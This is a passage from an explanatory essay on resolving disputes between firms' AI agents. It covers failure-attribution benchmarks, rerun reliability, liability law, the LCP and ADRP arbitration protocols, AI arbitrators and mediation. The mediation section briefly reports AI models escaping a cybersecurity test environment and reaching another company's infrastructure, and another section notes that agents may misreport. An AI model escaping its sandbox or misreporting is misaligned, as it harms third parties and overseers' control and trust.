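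*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to fall as logs get longer, and proposes filtering out steps that don't look suspicious before a model judges the rest. Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs that Chen and colleagues studied, the models found 52 percent of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8 percent of those in the first third. A misread instruction or a wrong unit, the kind of mistake that leads to 4,000 sacks, will often come early.

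### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure has a single correct explanation. For the study, three specialists, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2 percent were marked by all three specialists, 27.8 percent by two and 56.1 percent by only one. The specialists could disagree because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept it starting by writing code.

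These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two experts who agree on the main mistake may still differ on the minor ones. When Chen and colleagues asked annotators to name one agent and one step, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports agreement of 0.93 on a similar scale for software tasks, but its annotators sorted failures into broader categories, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task. Experts seem to agree much more on what kind of failure occurred than on exactly where it began.

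In and colleagues argue that single-answer benchmarks make models look worse than they are. They ran each model three times and compared its ranking of suspicious steps with the experts' ranking. On long logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, against 0.13 for a random ranking. On short logs, it scored 0.79 against 0.31. Combining models from different companies gave even better results.

Suppose the bakery sues its provider. The bakery's expert blames the planner for using the wrong sack weight. The provider's expert blames the buyer, because the bakery had switched off its check against past orders. Both experts can be honest and competent, and a tool that names only step 2 would show the tribunal only one side of the dispute. The tool should list every plausible cause, with reasons, so that the tribunal can decide which ones matter under the contract.

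Courts often deal with failures that have several causes. English courts usually ask whether a loss would have happened "but for" a breach, which resembles the test in Who&When. More than one breach can pass that test, and courts have no rule that only the earliest is treated as the legal cause.

### From one team to two firms

In all these benchmarks, the agents share a task, so everyone can agree that a run failed. The bakery and the mill have no common standard for failure. If the bakery's agent agrees to pay €24 a sack when it could have had €21, the run has failed for the bakery but gone well for the mill. To apply the definition of a decisive error, the firms would first have to agree on what Z measures. The best candidate is whether somebody broke the contract, because that standard is the same for both firms. But it covers only some disputes, and deciding whether there was a breach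 may be the hardest part of the case.

There is also no single log. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different owners, notes that such agents may have incentives to misreport. If a tribunal gives a tool only the bakery's log, the tool can only attribute the failure to one of the bakery's agents, even if the planner took the wrong weight from the mill's catalogue. Giving it both logs helps, but the tool must then choose between conflicting entries, and both logs may be incomplete.

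Rerunning a negotiation is also harder. Testing whether the mill's agent would have accepted an order for 400 sacks at the same price requires the version of that agent that ran that morning, with the same instructions. The mill might object to handing over its bargaining strategy, as B2C2 did with its trading software.

Even a technically careful rerun can mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of 24 simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 tasks when the tool failure rate was 5 percent, and in 20 when it was 20 percent. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and the differences disappeared once it was included. The final results happened to be the same throughout, so checking only those would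 have missed the problem. An expert who reruns the bakery's agent five times and gets the same order each time has therefore not shown that the agent did the same in the original transaction.

### The cause of a loss and the party that pays

Suppose the mill promises to deliver flour to the bakery by Monday morning. The mill's agent books a haulier for Monday, but the haulier's agent misreads the date and sends the lorry on Thursday. The bakery loses €6,000 in sales. A perfect failure-attribution tool would name the haulier's agent and the step at which it misread the date.

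The bakery's claim is still against the mill, because the mill promised the delivery. Under English law, the mill is normally liable for breaking the promise even if it was not careless. Under German law, it is responsible for the fault of the haulier it used to perform the contract. The mill can then claim against the haulier, but if the haulier's terms limit its liability to €1,000, the mill is left with a €5,000 loss even though none of its agents made a mistake.

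The step that caused a failure is only one of the facts that determine who pays. Others include what each firm promised, what it knew and which limits of liability apply. Under Article 8 of the UN Model Law, for example, who bore the loss on the order for 4,000 sacks depended on what the mill knew of the bakery's habits, but a failure-attribution tool would have returned the same result whatever the mill knew.

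It can also be hard to identify the firm behind an agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to another, which then calls an outside service. The log records the call but not the delegation, so it doesn't show which agent started the chain. Reid and colleagues point out that several firms or people may share the account through which an agent acts. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the injured party sees what the agent did, but the vendor holds the records that link the agent to its operator and can't efficiently find the right session from an outside complaint. This will rarely be a problem between regular trading partners, but it could be a serious one when two agents deal with each other online for the first time.

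### What a tribunal would need

A tool that finds the right step half the time doesn't meet even the "more likely than not" standard of English and American courts. Its accuracy at finding the responsible agent looks better, but with only two agents to choose from, random guessing would be right half the time.

Suppose a tool names the right firm's agent in 80 percent of two-firm disputes, whichever firm is at fault, and in this case it names the bakery's. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, the chance that the bakery's agent erred is 80 percent. If the other evidence puts that chance at only 20 percent, the tool's answer raises it to 50 percent, and the mill still hasn't proved that the bakery's agent erred. The tribunal can't do this calculation without an error rate from similar disputes, and none of the benchmarks described here includes disputes between firms.

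The tool should also be able to decline to answer. *VERSE* (2026), a system that diagnoses and improves the software around an agent, attaches a confidence level to each diagnosis. Diagnoses with confidence above 0.85 were 95 percent accurate, but only 45 percent of cases reached that level, and middling confidence levels overstated the system's accuracy. Its developers had planted a single fault in each run, so real disputes would probably be harder. A tribunal could reasonably give weight to the high-confidence diagnoses and disregard the rest, provided somebody had tested the confidence levels on comparable cases.

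Models also give inconsistent answers. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna twice about the same failures, it chose the same step 74 percent of the time. It did so 71 percent of the time when they reworded the prompt, and two different models agreed 62 percent of the time. A firm could therefore keep asking until it got an answer it liked. The parties should agree on the models, the prompt and the number of runs in advance, and disclose every result.

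The tribunal needs an explanation of the failure that the other side can check, so a fluent account is not enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an event in an agent's history should restore the agent to that point, change only that event and let the agent continue. That person should also report how closely an unchanged rerun matches the original. An exact match may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers, so the expert would have to compare success rates over many reruns.

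For the flour order, an expert could restore the planner just before step 2 and run it 20 times with the catalogue's wrong weight of 2.5 kilograms and 20 times with the correct weight of 25. If it orders 4,000 sacks in 18 of the first 20 runs and 400 in 19 of the second 20, the catalogue error very probably caused the order. If it usually orders 400 sacks even with the wrong weight, the catalogue error explains little, and the bakery would do better to look for a fault in the agent.

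## Arbitration for transactions between agents

Even if an expert shows why the bakery's agent ordered 4,000 sacks, somebody still has to decide who pays. A court will do so unless the bakery and the mill have agreed on arbitration, in which a private person or panel decides and the courts enforce the decision. Agents that close a deal in seconds won't stop to choose an arbitrator, so the agreement has to exist beforehand. Two proposals from 2026 address this need. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) ties a purchase to the seller's written terms, which can include an arbitration clause. The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP) is a full procedure with its own arbitrators, fees and deadlines.

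### How an agent accepts terms under LCP

The American Arbitration Association launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) on 24 June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry. Google, IBM and the payments firm Circle are among the founding contributors. *The Standard* sets out LCP's only requirement. Each seller puts a small file linking to its terms at the same fixed place on its website, and the terms must be a single document that an agent can download.

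Everything else is optional and comes in four levels. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, from a draft published before the launch, follows one firm's purchasing agent through all of them as it buys online services from the same seller:

| Level | What the seller adds | What the agent buys | How the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A link to its terms | A single request, for at most $10 | It reads the terms and pays |
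| 2 | A hash of the terms | A recurring plan | It checks the terms against the hash, then enrols |
| 3 | A demand for a signature | A $25,000 annual commitment | A person approves, then the agent signs |
| 4 | Arbitration rules, a place and contacts | A deal for which the buyer wants a named tribunal | As at level 3, after checking that its user allows those rules |

From level 2 upwards, the buyer's agent computes the hash of the document it downloaded and stops if the result doesn't match the hash the seller quoted. If the hashes match, according to the cryptocurrency research firm Four Pillars, the agent saves a copy, pays and gets a receipt containing the same hash. Neither side can later pass off a different document as the agreed terms. At level 1 there is no hash, so if the seller changes its terms the next day, the buyer's only evidence is its own saved copy.

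This would not have settled much of the flour dispute. At level 2, the record would show the mill's standard terms but not whether the bakery ordered 400 sacks or 4,000. At level 3, the agent signs the hash together with the details of the deal, so the bakery's signature could cover the quantity. LCP doesn't record when a withdrawal arrives, though the terms could specify when a withdrawal takes effect.

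LCP leaves the choice of law and tribunal to the seller, who in the example names the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules and New York. Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, said in its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that sellers can also leave out a dispute clause. The file has a single entry for "jurisdiction", which Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* treats as choosing both the forum and the governing law. But a tribunal in New York can apply German sales law, so the terms themselves should state the forum and the governing law separately.

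No tribunal appears to have decided a dispute under LCP yet. Four Pillars thinks its legal force still has to be proved in a real case, and notes that nothing compels sellers to adopt it. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which run some of the largest protocols for agent purchases, are not founding contributors. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only makes its terms provable.

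### What makes a clause and an award enforceable

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act makes a written arbitration clause in a commercial contract enforceable except on grounds, such as fraud, that would defeat any contract. If one side sues anyway, the court sends the case to arbitration. The winner can ask a court to confirm the arbitrator's decision, called an award, which then has the force of a judgment. The court can refuse only on narrow grounds, for instance if the arbitrator was evidently partial, refused to hear important evidence or exceeded the powers the parties had granted. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts is not enough.

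The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with similar exceptions. No treaty on court judgments has nearly as many members, so if the bakery and the mill were in different countries, an award would often be easier to enforce than a judgment.

The winner of an arbitration can lose its award because of how the arbitrator used AI. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, decided on 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision to the AI, and held that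 an error of law was not a ground for annulment.

When firms agree in advance to an AI tribunal, nobody delegates the decision without their knowledge, but courts in some countries could still reject the award. French law, for example, requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons.

### Consent to a clause that only the agent read

Suppose the mill's terms contain an arbitration clause, the bakery's agent accepts them, and nobody at the bakery reads them. *Appendix E* acknowledges that there is no binding authority on whether an agent's purchase at level 1 commits its user to the seller's terms.

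If both users are firms, an arbitration clause their agents agreed to probably binds them. Under the American statute on electronic transactions and the UN Model Law, a contract can bind a user even if no person reviewed it, and the arbitration clause is one of its terms. The case is strongest if the user told its agent which clauses to accept. In the level 4 example, the buyer did this by listing three acceptable sets of arbitration rules in its instructions.

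A bakery that only told its agent to buy flour has better arguments against an arbitration clause. American courts usually enforce terms behind a web link only if the customer knew of them or should have noticed them, and no customer will notice a file meant for software. The mill would have to argue that the bakery knew whatever its agent read, a question the Singapore courts left open in *Quoine*. German law also disregards standard terms so unusual that the other side could not have expected them, even between businesses. An ordinary arbitration clause in a flour contract would probably pass that test, but one that sent disputes to a tribunal owned by the mill might not.

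The bakery might also accept the clause by its later conduct. McCormack describes a manufacturer whose misconfigured agent accepts a harsh liability clause in 12,000 transactions over a weekend. On Monday the firm takes delivery and pays the invoices as usual. McCormack considers most of those deals ratified, meaning the firm has approved them by taking the benefits. A court might disagree, because American agency law normally requires someone to know the material facts before ratifying a deal, and nobody at the firm had read the clause.

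Arguments like these can slow arbitration. American courts usually decide for themselves whether the parties agreed to arbitrate, but let the arbitrator decide whether a mistake invalidates the whole contract. A bakery that wanted to delay could therefore go to court and argue that its agent had no authority to accept the arbitration clause.

Some countries give consumers more protection against arbitration clauses. In Germany, an arbitration agreement binds a consumer only if the consumer personally signed it, by hand or with a certified electronic signature. In the UK, an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer for claims of up to £5,000. American courts generally enforce these clauses against consumers, even when the clauses rule out class actions, so American consumers have the most to lose if agents can accept arbitration clauses for them.

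### ADRP from filing to payment

In *ADRP*, Stone (2026) asks users to approve arbitration before their agents start trading. Each user signs an "arbitration mandate" that names the arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. The signed mandate is much better evidence of consent than an agent's visit to a web page, though Stone warns that it doesn't guarantee that a court will order arbitration. The draft also has no rule for two firms whose mandates specify different laws.

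ADRP is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it has no standing as a standard. Stone wrote the first version in April 2026 and revised it in September, and the current version expires on 8 March 2027. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which would choose the arbitrators. ADRP covers only trade between businesses in the United States, and Stone wants a 90-day trial before anyone relies on it.

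Stone's central claim is that valid cryptographic proof of what an agent did doesn't show that it fulfilled the contract. A signed log can prove that an agent delivered a report, but not that the report was any good. Stone also says that about 40 percent of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, are about unclear specifications rather than whether something happened, but cites only Kleros's website for this. The central claim is right whatever the exact share. In the purchase of the wrong water filter, every signature was valid, but the filter didn't fit.

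Under ADRP, software decides technical questions, such as whether someone altered a log or an agent exceeded its mandate, and arbitrators decide whether the goods or services met the contract. Before the sale, the parties can write acceptance tests that software can run, such as a check for a required file format, so that fewer disputes need arbitrators.

A dispute that goes to arbitrators passes through these stages:

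1. **Flagged:** An agent may alert its user to a problem, but the alert has no legal effect.
2. **Filed:** The user, or someone the user has appointed, files the dispute and pays a fee of 10 percent of the transaction. An outside payment firm keeps holding the buyer's money.
3. **Assigned:** Software picks arbitrators at random from SwarmSync's list.
4. **Evidence open:** The parties submit signed items, which form a hash chain.
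5. **Under review:** The arbitrators consider the case.
6. **Ruled:** They release the money to the seller, refund the buyer or split it.
7. **Settled:** The payment firm carries out the ruling.

The deadlines and fees depend on the tier. A third tier, for transactions that settle instantly, allows no disputes at all.

| | Middle tier, up to $1,000 | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
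| Filing fee | $1 to $100 | $50 to $1,000 |
| Who decides | Panel of AI arbitrators | Panel of human arbitrators |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Evidence | 20 files, 10 MB in total | 20 files, 10 MB in total |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee and goes to five new arbitrators, four of whom must agree. Their decision is final.

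These rules give neither firm in the flour dispute a way to make the other hand over its server records. Stone sets no length for the evidence stage, and 24 hours is very little time for human arbitrators to compare two firms' logs. If the arbitrators miss their deadline, a table in the draft gives the buyer a refund, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing new arbitrators.

The procedure for technical disputes is also incomplete. Stone assigns these disputes to a program and forbids sending them to arbitrators, but the program published in the draft needs a ruling signed by an arbitrator. It checks the signatures and carries out the ruling, but has no step for deciding whether an agent exceeded its mandate. A complete version would still need a rule on who pays when the seller couldn't see the agent's limit.

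### A hotel in the wrong Portland

Stone illustrates the procedure with a small business whose agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon. The mandate specified only "Portland". The agent flags the problem, and the business files a dispute and pays a $25 fee. The AI panel decides that the agent's choice was reasonable but that the business meant Oregon. It returns $175 to the business and gives $75 to the hotel. The business also loses half its fee, so the mistake costs it $87.50.

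Nothing in the example suggests that the hotel did anything wrong. It offered a room in Maine, the agent booked it, and the hotel had no reason to know that the customer wanted to be in Oregon. Under ordinary contract law, the buyer would probably have to pay the full $250, unless the hotel's cancellation terms reduced that amount, and could then try to recover the money from its agent's provider. Under ADRP, the hotel loses $175 and the provider pays nothing, because only the buyer and the seller can be parties. Two firms might still prefer a quick split to a long argument over $250. But a hotel that expected many such rulings would need to raise its prices or refuse bookings from agents.

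### What AI arbitrators do now

The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system doesn't decide cases by itself. It handles two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it.

The parties submit their arguments and evidence, then check the AI's summaries of them. The AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final version. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for correcting the AI's errors.

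The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* reports that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35 to 45 percent less, but it gives no accuracy figure. The association could publish how often human arbitrators change the result in the AI's draft, or how often the draft matches the decision of an arbitrator who hasn't seen it. The second figure would be more useful, because a reviewer who starts from a fluent draft may be inclined to agree with it. The parties can't check for this, since they never see the draft or the AI's analysis of the issues.

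The association trained the system on its own construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*. The law firm asks which cases these were and who won them, because a system trained mostly on awards for contractors might favour contractors.

Disputes between agents might suit this method because most of the evidence is already in writing. The flour dispute would be a hard first case, though, because the arbitrator would have to decide which of two logs to trust. The savings are also too small to make arbitration worthwhile for cheap purchases. If an ordinary arbitration cost $10,000, a 45 percent saving would reduce that to $5,500, still far more than the hotel room was worth. ADRP's AI panels would be much cheaper because no person reviews each ruling, but the lack of review also makes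 them riskier.

### Mediation with joint technical sessions

A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement but can't impose one. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, a 2026 article from JAMS, another large American provider of arbitration and mediation, argues that mediation suits some disputes between firms that operate AI systems. The article is a response to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One firm's AI system can harm another firm when the two have no contract, and therefore no arbitration clause.

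One proposal is to hold joint technical sessions, in which neutral experts help both companies establish a shared account of what happened without putting their trade secrets on the public record. The argument for them is that only a few engineers on each side may understand what happened, and each company will describe its own conduct favourably. A court can award damages, but that doesn't change how the companies test their systems. Once they have a shared account, the companies could make binding commitments about testing and about warning each other when one company's system reaches the other's.

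The bakery and the mill could use the same method. A neutral engineer could examine both servers and rerun both agents without showing either firm the other's bargaining strategy. If the engineer found that the withdrawal had sat in the mill's queue for thirty seconds, the firms might share the cost of the lorries, fix the queue and keep trading. But the mill can refuse to take part if it expects the engineer to find something embarrassing.

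The JAMS author acknowledges that mediation can't replace forensic investigations, mandatory reports to regulators or the rights of third parties. When the public needs an authoritative finding, a court, a regulator or an independent investigation has to provide it. The author also takes seriously the objection that the rest of the industry can't learn from a private settlement.

### Speed, fairness and who runs the tribunal

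Speed and low cost are strong arguments for using arbitration in small deals between firms. A card dispute can take 190 days and suing over $250 makes no sense, so an imperfect ruling within a day may well be better than no remedy.

The argument is weaker for consumers. A chargeback normally costs them nothing, while a filing fee could discourage them from complaining about a cheap product. Sellers write the terms and appear before the same arbitrators repeatedly, so an arbitration provider has a reason to keep sellers happy. A proposed class action already accuses the American Arbitration Association of monopolising consumer arbitration. In November 2026 the association asked a federal court in Arizona to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*.

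Private rulings also leave the law undeveloped. The *Quoine* judgments were public, so scholars could criticise them and trading firms could change their contracts. If arbitrators decide most disputes between agents, other people may not find out what a mill should notice about an unusual order. To address this, ADRP indexes every ruling and requires later arbitrators to follow similar ones or explain why they didn't. But each ruling contains only a hash of its reasons, and Stone doesn't specify who may read the reasons themselves.

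The people who run these schemes also have their own interests. McCormack argues that the American Arbitration Association is a credible neutral because it is a nonprofit with no commercial stake in the volume of transactions. But it charges fees for the cases it handles, so it gains if more sellers name it in their terms.

ADRP has a more serious conflict of interest. SwarmSync chooses the arbitrators, who can order a user who brings a "frivolous" dispute to forfeit the whole filing fee, and that money may help fund the pool of arbitrators. Stone also suggests limiting each user's filings to 0.5 percent of its transactions over 30 days. Applied literally, this limit would require a firm to make 200 transactions a month to file a single dispute, and the bakery places about four orders a month. Arbitrators would be more expensive but easier to trust if neither the platform nor the seller selected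 them and they were paid the same whatever they decided.
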